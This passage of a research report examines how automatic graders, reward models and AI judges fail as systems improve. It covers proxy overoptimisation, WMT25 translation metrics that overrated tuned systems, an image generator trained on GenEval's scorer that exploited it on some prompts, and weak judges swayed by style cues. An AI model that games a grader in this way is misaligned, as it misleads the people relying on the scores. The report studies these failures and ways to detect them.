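Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table uses made-up values, with α = 1 and two values of β.

| Responses to choose from (*n*) | *d* | R if β = 0.25 | R if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
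| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 responses, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the value of d where it occurs. In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, so larger ones could withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

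Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d), and α was nearly the same for every size of proxy. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The size of the system being optimised mattered less than one might expect. Against the same proxy, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the proxy's scores were too high by almost the same amount for each. This is mildly reassuring about weak graders, because the stronger system did not exploit the proxy's errors faster. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

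Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data adds less to it than the last. The value of √(log M) rises by 0.42 between 600 and 6,000 comparisons, but by only 0.37 between 6,000 and 60,000.

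They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence, or d², and *p* is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, however well the reward model uses its data. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. They too used a gold model instead of people, and they tested selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning without retraining the system.

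### Why optimised systems are overrated

A grader's score for an output is the output's true quality plus an error. Choosing the output with the highest score therefore favours outputs with positive errors. Suppose one translation of a sentence deserves 80 and the grader gives it 75, while another deserves 76 and gets 82. The system keeps the second, which is worse and overrated by 6 points. The system selects this way for every sentence, so the errors accumulate, whereas they would normally tend to cancel.

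If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Such random error halves the apparent gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words no longer help.

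When a system improves without being optimised against the grader, the grader tends to underrate it instead, as GenEval did with Gemini. This happens because the grader comes to fail more good outputs than it passes bad ones. A judge that misses faults can still overrate such a system. When a leaderboard includes both kinds of system, the two errors can add up, with the optimised system scored too high and the stronger one too low.

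### WMT25: the automatic and human rankings

Many translation systems now produce several candidates for each passage and choose one automatically. Some use quality estimation, in which a learned metric scores each candidate without a reference translation. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate against the others as if they were references and keeps the one with the best average score. Eleven of the 36 teams at WMT's 2025 competition reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation.

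The organisers published an automatic ranking, combining three trained metrics with two language-model judges, before the human one was ready. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidate translations in these ways.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human ranking was quite different from the automatic one at the top. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. People ranked it considerably lower, and its best result was between first and third, for English–Korean. In the human ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in 14 language pairs.

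The graders' scores differed for English to Egyptian Arabic translation. CometKiwi and XCOMET are trained metrics, and GPT-4.1 was one of the language-model judges.

| System | Automatic place, of 37 | CometKiwi | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 |
| CommandA-WMT | 5 | 0.621 | 0.311 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 |
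| Command A | 15 | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 |

People ranked Command A third for Egyptian Arabic. CommandA-WMT is a version of the same model that its developers tuned further and combined with minimum Bayes risk decoding. The automatic ranking put it ten places above Command A for Egyptian Arabic, but people must have ranked it lower, because its best human result in any language pair was fifth or sixth, for English–Czech. Because the two systems share a base model, this is better evidence of overoptimisation than a comparison between unrelated systems.

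The cause is less certain for Shy-hunyuan-MT. In their summary of its methods, the organisers list preference tuning but not selection among candidates. In preference tuning, a model learns to favour the better of two translations. If a metric decided which one was better, the model would also have learned that metric's errors.

Selection can still improve translations. Algharb used both minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, and people ranked it first for English–Chinese.

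The automatic ranking also affected which systems people evaluated. For each language pair, the organisers took the eight best "constrained" systems (small models with open weights), then added the highest-ranked remaining systems, usually to reach a total of 18. IRB-MT came 22nd in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic and qualified only because the organisers reserved places for constrained systems. People then ranked it seventh. A large commercial model with the same automatic score would have missed the human evaluation, so nobody would have discovered the error.

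### WMT26: people evaluate every system

The organisers changed this procedure for 2026. Kocmi (2026) promised in his announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, that humans would evaluate every system, with no filtering by automatic metrics. To make this affordable, WMT (2026) planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on. The organisers reserved the right to leave out broken systems and, if there were extremely many entries, some of the worst large ones. They also decided not to release preliminary automatic results. The evaluation has since taken place, and *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the organisers' findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

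Teams still select translations with automatic judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. The new procedure makes the final ranking independent of the graders that teams optimise against, though it does not prevent this kind of overoptimisation.

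### Flow-GRPO: training on GenEval's score

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, using GenEval's own grading software as the reward. The training prompts were generated with GenEval's official scripts, and any that matched the test prompts were removed. For counting prompts, the reward was 1 minus the error in the number of objects as a fraction of the correct number, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75.

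| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The trained model scored higher than GPT-4o's 0.84. Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. On object types left out of training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though the score for textures fell slightly. The model had therefore learned something about arranging objects, in addition to anything it learned about the detector.

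A score of 0.95 is still suspiciously high, since even a perfect generator would have scored only about 0.83 with GenEval's 2023 error rate. The training may have taught the model to draw objects in ways the detector recognises easily. The pictures may be correct, but the score doesn't show that the model follows prompts better than GPT-4o does.

To check whether the training had damaged the pictures, Liu and colleagues used four other automatic scores on prompts from DrawBench. They trained the model with and without a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval, although picture quality had clearly deteriorated only in the version without the penalty. On DeQA, a learned measure of image quality, the original model scored 4.07, the version with the penalty 4.01 and the version without it 2.77.

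*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used human ratings to compare versions of Flow-GRPO trained with other rewards with a method that keeps training the reward model against the generator. When the goal was to render text correctly, both methods reached an accuracy of 0.91, up from 0.58 for the base model, but people rated the new method's pictures higher for attractiveness, quality and match to the prompt. They also rated its pictures higher when the reward was PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images, so even a grader built from human preferences did not capture differences that people could see.

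### Remedies and their limits

Using several graders should help, because an output that exploits one grader's errors may not exploit another's, but averaging their scores can't correct an error they all share. WMT25's ranking combined five scores partly to limit the effect of any one grader's errors, and still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. Kocmi and colleagues point out that learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and that some teams had used the organisers' own judging method, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward model. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used reward models for attractiveness, human preference and match to the prompt, and found that none penalised structural defects in pictures.

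Another remedy is to retrain the grader on the system's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount, and each round would need new human labels. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining doesn't reduce the loss from random error, because a new grader makes random errors too.

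Developers can also stop optimising early, but they cannot use the grader's own score to decide when, because it keeps rising after true quality has peaked. They need human labels, or at least a grader that was not used in the optimisation.

A KL penalty limits how far the system can move from its starting point, but evidence that it does more than that is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Liu and colleagues found that it did better than early stopping, since their model reached the full GenEval score with almost no loss of image quality, though training took longer. The two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold model both scored the overall quality of a response, while GenEval ignores most of what makes a picture look good, so a penalty could protect that quality without lowering the reward.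 Liu and colleagues also report that, even with the penalty, their model exploited the grader on some prompts.

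## How long the lags lasted, how they were found and why replacement is hard

The table compares seven graders that researchers kept using after newer systems had outgrown them. It includes CIDEr, the overlap score from the 2015 captioning competition. It leaves out the learned metrics that misranked systems at WMT25, because teams had selected translations that scored well on those metrics. Question marks indicate uncertain dates or entries.

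| Grader | Entry into service | First evidence of failure | General recognition | Replacement | Use today | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2002 | 2006 | 2022 | Partial, by COMET and others | Most translation papers | Too low for good translations worded unlike the reference |
| CIDEr | 2015 | 2015 | ? | None by 2021 | ? | Too high for machine captions compared with human ones |
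| FID | 2017 | 2020? | 2023 | None | Standard | Too harsh on diffusion models |
| CLIPScore | 2021 | 2024? | ? | Partial, by VQAScore | Common, but nobody has counted | No steady direction |
| GPT-4 as judge | 2023 | 2025? | ? | Partial, by newer judges | Its benchmarks remain in use | No steady direction |
| GenEval | 2023 | 2025 | 2026? | Partial, by GenEval 2 | Common, sometimes as a secondary score | Too low for strong generators |
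| Omni-Judge | 2024 | 2026 | Too early to say | Partial, by various graders | ? | Usually too low for strong models |

Some of the uncertain dates depend on what counts as evidence. Winoground exposed CLIP's weakness in 2022, but the test of CLIPScore on generated images came two years later. JudgeBench tested GPT-4o, the successor to the judge that most benchmarks used, and compared its choices with known answers instead of human judgments.

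### What the dates show

BLEU had the longest lag, at sixteen years from the 2006 critique to the WMT organisers' advice to stop using it, although it worked better for part of that time. FID's faults took about three years to become common knowledge. Later human labels give a rough starting date for the lag in only one of the seven cases, GenEval, where it lasted about sixteen months.

Researchers often kept using a grader after its weakness was known. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a way of steering image generators, calls GenEval "substantially saturated" and relies mainly on GenEval 2, but still reports GenEval scores. GenEval's grader had failed 227 of EPIC's pictures, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met their prompts. *EPIC* left its published GenEval score unchanged, which was reasonable because a corrected score would not have been comparable with other methods' uncorrected ones.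 GPT-5.5 had also checked only the failures, so its corrections could only raise the score.

The newer graders failed sooner. BLEU had been in use for four years and FID for about three before anyone published evidence against them. Flux.1-dev, which GenEval misjudged, came out ten months after GenEval, and the audit of Omni-Judge came fifteen months after Omni-Judge's release. Faster progress may explain the difference, but some of it comes from when the comparison was made. A grader from 2024 can appear in the table only if it had failed by 2026, so any that last longer are missing. CIDEr doesn't fit the trend, because it ranked machine captions above human ones in the same competition that adopted it.

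These seven cases were chosen because someone found a failure, so they cannot show how often fixed graders fail. Nobody has counted the graders that stayed reliable, which probably include programs that compare whole numbers or check formal proofs. Failures that nobody has looked for are also missing. The cases overlap too, since BLEU and CIDEr both count shared words, GenEval uses CLIP to identify colours, and Omni-Judge was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Still, BLEU, FID and GenEval are enough to show that a field does not always drop a grader once its faults are known.

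### What would have exposed the failures earlier

Fresh human labels exposed BLEU's misranking in 2005, FID's bias against diffusion models and GenEval's drift. Such labels are the most direct evidence but are expensive to collect. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 judgements for their audit. They asked about image quality separately so that raters would be less likely to fail a picture for being ugly.

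A much smaller check could have caught GenEval's error when Flux.1-dev came out in August 2024. Suppose GenEval misjudged 17% of Flux's pictures, its overall error rate in 2023, and its score was 10 points too low. On *n* pictures, the difference between GenEval's pass rate and people's would have a standard error of about 40/√*n* points. With 150 pictures that is 3.3 points, so a 10-point error would stand out. With three raters per picture, the check would take 450 judgements.

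Showing that GenEval had misjudged one generator relative to another would have taken more pictures. Its error in comparing Flux.1-dev with Stable Diffusion 3 medium was only about 5 points, and both generators' scores are uncertain, so reaching the same level of confidence would have taken about 1,200 pictures from each.

A newer judge can reduce the human work by narrowing down which answers people need to check. Ballon and colleagues sampled only answers on which two judges disagreed, so they needed mathematicians for just 100 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers. This method was available from the start, because Gao and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with a better judge, GPT-4o, in 2024. Someone could have repeated the comparison whenever a stronger model appeared. However, the method misses any mistake that both judges make, and it needs a better judge, which would have been a problem for BLEU in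 2006.

Scoring human work with the grader takes even less work, and needs no raters if suitable human work already exists. It revealed CIDEr's failure in 2015 and later showed that generators were getting better FIDs than real photographs. Anyone could have run these checks on the day the grader came out. However, human work scoring below machine work is a clear warning only when people still do the task better than machines. A good result also proves little. CLIPScore ranked human captions above those of four machines but still performed at chance on some generated pictures. Real photographs would probably have done well on GenEval too, since its detector was trained on photographs.

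Bunched scores are easy to notice but hard to interpret. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) describes a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English in which a language model compares each system's translations with those of 20 fixed systems. The six best of those 20 scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on COMET, but between 8.8 and 9.9 out of 10 on the new benchmark. The wider spread does not prove that the new scores are more accurate, because Lin and Lensenmayer chose the 20 systems so that the new judge's verdicts would space them roughly evenly.

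Checking for scores bunched near the maximum would also have missed the problems with GenEval and Omni-Judge, because both wrongly failed good outputs. Checks like this are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect human labels.

### Why old scores do not convert

Replacing a grader makes earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. Comparing them requires regrading the old systems' outputs with the new grader, which is possible only if those outputs still exist.

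Regrading saved outputs with a new judge can be cheap. Scoring one system on JP-TL-Bench takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. Lin and Lensenmayer treat scores as comparable only if the fixed systems, the judge, its prompt and settings, and the software that combines the verdicts all stay the same. If they changed the judge, they would therefore also have to compare the 20 fixed systems with one another again. That took 14,002 comparisons the first time and would cost about $66 at the same prices. But a score published without the outputs behind it cannot be updated this way.

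A formula for converting old scores into new ones would avoid this work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether one exists. They used the old and new versions of three judges to score 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which they had human reviewers' ratings. They also ran the same version twice to see how much the results varied by chance.

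| Change of judge | Average change in score, in standard deviations | Separation of sound from flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over a rerun of the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% | 14 points |

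The changes went in different directions, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Two of the three new judges were much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so keeping the old version would also have had a disadvantage.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. If every score moves by the same amount, a simple correction restores the old scale. If the proposals' ranking changes, no formula based only on the old scores can recover the new order, and the judge has to score everything again. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, nobody should use it for that task.

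Qwen's change was mostly an overall shift in scores, so adding or subtracting a constant could correct its average. A constant can't correct Gemma's change, because Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest but more lenient on those they rated highest. A formula that also stretches the scale might, but for both Qwen and Gemma, such a formula explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

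Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's count did. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. The model still told good code reviews from bad ones normally, so a new version can fail at one task while working normally on another.

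Zhang and Yang propose testing each new judge with about 200 calls on a small set of proposals. They set the test's thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them to a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test correctly showed that the newer judge was stricter, but it understated how often the two versions would disagree about whether a proposal passed the cutoff. They disagreed in 12.5% of cases on the small set and 33% on a larger one. A correction fitted to the small set reduced disagreement on the larger set to 19%.

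### Upgrades that bring little

Changing the judge is worth the disruption only if the new one is better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring models on two upgrade paths, Qwen3 models of increasing size (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up, where accuracy on LLMBar, an adversarial test, rose from 46% to 62%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points.

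The study could have missed small gains from the other upgrades, because its datasets had between 419 and 1,997 examples and correcting for 18 tests requires strong evidence. Larger upgrades do help, as GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o on JudgeBench shows. These findings favour replacing a judge rarely and with a much better one, because even a small upgrade can make new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

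The best judge also depended on the task. A different model did best on each of LLMBar, a general test called PandaLM and a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. Asking the same judge several times didn't help much. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it usually repeated its mistakes.

Models trained specifically as judges seem easier to replace. Singh and colleagues describe judges trained on stronger models' answers as "drop-in replacements" for older ones, because they lose little accuracy on weaker models' answers. But two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different answers, so replacing one with the other may still change individual systems' scores.

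### Anchor sets

Sometimes a judge changes without its users knowing. A company may monitor its chatbot with a judge that another company hosts and updates. If the scores fall, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

An anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human labels, can show whether a chatbot's score fell because the chatbot got worse or because the judge changed. Suppose a judge gives the anchors an average of 0.70 and the chatbot's latest answers 0.72, and the chatbot's average later falls to 0.64. If the judge still gives the anchors 0.70, the chatbot has probably become worse. If the anchors' average has fallen to 0.62, the judge has changed, because the anchors are the same outputs as before.

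Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a continuous test. The judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again at regular intervals. If its score is *y* and the human label is *h*, both from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is g = (y − h + 1)/2. Let *q* be the average gap at the start. To detect a stricter judge, the test keeps a running total that begins at 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(q − g)

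where λ is a positive number chosen from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says that the total has at most a 1 in *T* chance of ever reaching *T*. A second total, with a minus sign in place of the plus, detects a more lenient judge. Li tracked five qualities in both directions, which makes ten totals. An alarm at 100 therefore keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

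The usual method is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new result. In Li's experiment, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each new test was another chance for error.

The number of anchors mattered a lot. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of chatbot answers. With 200 anchors and one recheck for every five answers, the test detected the change in all 60 runs, but usually took about 500 answers to do so. With 50 anchors and one recheck for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four runs. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, the test with 50 anchors reacted too slowly, and the monitoring system wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. A benchmark's organisers have an easier task, because they can rescore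 every anchor before and after a planned change.

An anchor set alone would not have caught GenEval's failure. GenEval's detector never changed, so it would score pictures that people labelled in 2023 the same way today, however badly it judged pictures from newer generators. Only labels on new systems' outputs can show whether a judge still grades those systems accurately. A benchmark that also needs to detect changes in the judge itself has to keep its old anchors while regularly adding new ones.

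### Stricter human raters

Anyone who adds human labels over several years assumes that people's standards stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the better of two answers, call a tie or say that both are bad. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024.

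For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

The share also rose by 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English, which suggests that harder questions were not the only cause. The data do not include the text of the questions, so this can't be checked directly. Among returning voters, each compared with their own earlier votes, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the rise. People who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The most likely cause is that people had become used to better models, though the votes can't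 show whether they expected more or just noticed more faults. The data end in August 2024, so the trend may have slowed since.

Human labels therefore need anchors too. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. Across 18 models, this reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points. Organisers of a human evaluation could make the same correction by including some old outputs in every new round.

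Changes in raters' standards may also have affected the evidence on GenEval. In 2023, human raters scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 7 points higher than GenEval did. In the 2025 audit, human raters scored it 2 points lower than GenEval did. Stricter raters could explain this change, but so could the two studies' different prompts and instructions. If raters did become stricter, GenEval's scores for the newest generators would be even further below what people in 2023 would have given them. The audit's comparison of older and newer generators is more reliable because it collected labels for all eight in one study. If the 2025 raters had also judged some of the 2023 pictures, the results would have shown whether standards had changed.

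## When a weaker grader can still be trusted

Human labels are expensive and raters' standards shift, so researchers need to know how far they can trust a weak grader when they have few labels. In several experiments, graders much weaker than the systems they scored still ranked those systems roughly correctly.

### Choosing the better of two answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether a judge can rank models by accuracy without an answer key. They used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, which mostly test reasoning, mathematics and academic knowledge, and SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out their answers. The judge, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b, saw two models' answers to the same question and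 chose the one it rated more likely to be correct.

Remeli and Hardt combined these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength θᵢ. The probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a system that leads by 1 in strength wins 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices.

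On four of the five benchmarks, this ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by true accuracy, and it put only 6% to 9% of pairs of models in the wrong order. But gpt-oss-20b was in the better half of the models on those four, so they are not a severe test of a weak judge. SimpleQA is a severe test, because gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. gpt-oss-20b's choices still put 43 of the 55 pairs in the right order.

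The same judge also marked each answer right or wrong individually, again without a reference. On the four easier benchmarks, marking gave slightly more accurate rankings than comparing. On SimpleQA, the results varied widely by judge. The table gives Kendall's tau, where 1 is the correct order and 0 is the value expected by chance.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau, comparing answers | Tau, marking answers |
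|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Comparing answers worked better than marking them for three of the four weak judges, but the test slightly favored comparing. When a model declined to answer, phi-4 usually marked it wrong, which lowered the ranking of cautious models such as Claude. Phi-4 could not make that mistake in the comparisons because Remeli and Hardt had removed declined answers from them. On the other four benchmarks, which are better evidence, phi-4's comparisons reached a tau of 0.51 to 0.91, while its marks reached only −0.09 to 0.44.

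Gemma's result shows that a bad grader can rank models well by luck. Gemma passed 91% of attempted answers, which is far too many. But it rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from each of the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% from each of the three most accurate. That difference was enough to get most of the order right.

### Why comparing can work when marking fails

To mark a single answer, a judge needs a threshold for how plausible an answer must be to pass. If the threshold is too low, as Gemma's was, nearly everything passes and the marks carry little information. Comparing two answers to the same question removes the need for a threshold, because the judge's general leniency and the question's difficulty affect both answers equally. The judge only has to pick the more plausible one.

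A weak judge can rank two systems correctly even if it picks the right answer only a little more often than chance. Suppose that on 100 questions, only system A is right on 20, only system B is right on 10, and both are right or both wrong on the other 70. If the judge picks the right answer 60% of the time when only one system is right, and chooses at random otherwise, it will choose A 12 + 4 + 35 = 51 times on average and B 49 times. A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2, but with enough questions A will reliably come first.

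This works only if the judge chooses at random when it can't tell which answer is better. If B's style led it to choose B in 55% of the 70 ties, A would win only 47.5 times on average, and adding more questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Ties of this kind made up about 58% of the comparisons in Remeli and Hardt's data, but the judge's choices on them were not random, since a ranking built from the ties alone still had a tau of 0.68. One reason was that weaker models often kept going after their final answer and repeated themselves, which made judges less likely to choose them. Remeli and Hardt confirmed this by adding repetition to answers from BIG-Bench Hard, with o3 as the judge. When both answers were correct or both were incorrect, adding repetition to the first cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one was correct, added repetition made no clear difference.

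So the ranking was partly accurate because bad models also happened to produce untidy output. If a developer removed the repetition without making the model more accurate, the model would probably rise in the ranking. Remeli and Hardt did not test what happens when developers train a model to win comparisons. They did find that correcting for the judge's bias toward certain styles and toward models from its own family changed the rankings only slightly.

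The models also differed widely in ability, which makes ranking easier. On SimpleQA, their accuracy ranged from about 4% to 54%. Remeli and Hardt had dropped models that were within 1 point of another, though including them for GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. The study therefore supports using a weak judge to sort a broad field of models, but it is weaker evidence that such a judge can rank two leading models that are 2 points apart.

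### Earlier models judging later ones

In October 2026, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested weak judges on a harder task: predicting how capable a new model is when it already gets every question right. The researchers grouped models into half-year periods and took their judge from the three strongest models of the previous period. They called a question saturated if all three had solved it. The judge saw two correct solutions to a saturated question, including the models' reasoning where available, and had to say which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders.

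The researchers first had the judge compare older models whose abilities they knew. This showed how strongly its choices responded to differences in ability:

log-odds of winning = k × (difference in ability)

They then had it compare each new model with the older ones and used *k* to convert its choices into an ability estimate. Suppose *k* is 0.8 and a new model beats an older one of ability 0.5 in 75% of comparisons. The log-odds are log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.10/0.8 = 1.87. The final prediction was a weighted average of many such estimates, pulled slightly towards the older models' average.

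To check the predictions, the researchers measured each new model's ability on harder questions not shown to the judge. For scale, the best mathematics model of late 2024 had an ability of −0.73 and the best of late 2025 had 1.64. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.5. Having the judge rate each solution from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01. Guessing that every new model was as able as the average older one gave 1.37, but this guess is easy to beat because it ignores progress.

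The predictions were most reliable in coding and cybersecurity, and they got no worse as the gap between the new and old models grew. On coding, they beat the simple guess for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the models' reasoning was hidden. A clearly weaker judge could still get some information about these models' ability from how they worked.

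One of the paper's examples suggests that the judge preferred an answer because it included a derivation, whether or not the derivation was right. Two models answered a physics question correctly, and the stronger one included a derivation. The judge correctly preferred the stronger model's answer, whichever answer it saw first, but didn't notice that the derivation gave a sum as 1 when it should have been 2. When it rated the answers separately, it gave both a 6.

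That kind of cue works only while it remains correlated with ability. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, appeared in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated five of them in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0, about as much as the best models gained over the following year. The judges' mean squared error was 6.20 for these five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same months. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still large.

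A grader's familiarity with the kind of model it grades may matter more than its strength. In science, judges and reference models from late 2025 predicted the abilities of early-2026 models with an error of 0.25, compared with 10.39 for those from 2023. But models two periods older than the references were as hard to predict as models two periods newer. If weakness were the only problem, the older, less capable models should have been easier.

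### World champions graded by a chess program

Chess players argued about weak graders long before language models existed. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used a chess program called Crafty to decide who was the strongest player of all time. Crafty examined the moves that fourteen world champions had played in their title matches and calculated how much worse each move was than its own choice. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss and ranked first.

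Crafty's rating was about 2620, below that of many of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measured how closely people played like Crafty. Crafty itself would by definition get a perfect score, and programs much stronger than Crafty would tend to be ranked in reverse order of strength, because the stronger a program is, the less it plays like Crafty. In one of Riis's examples, Crafty's analysis counted a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns and did not include it among the top 20 moves.

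Guid and Bratko answered Riis's criticism with a calculation, published alongside it. It assumes that three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, that the program finds it in 70%, and that each position has ten inferior moves, all equally likely to be chosen by mistake. The program credits a player when both find the best move or both make the same mistake. For the first player, this happens in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3/10 = 63.3% of positions. The other two get 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are much too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is only as strong as the program still comes last.

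The calculation assumes that the program's mistakes are independent of the players'. Suppose instead that all three players find the best move wherever the program does, and that when a player and the program both go wrong, they choose the same bad move one time in ten. The first player then agrees with the program in 70% + 1% = 71% of positions, the second in 72% and the third in 73%. This reverses the order, as Riis predicted. Each side's conclusion followed from its own assumption, and only data could show which assumption was closer to the truth.

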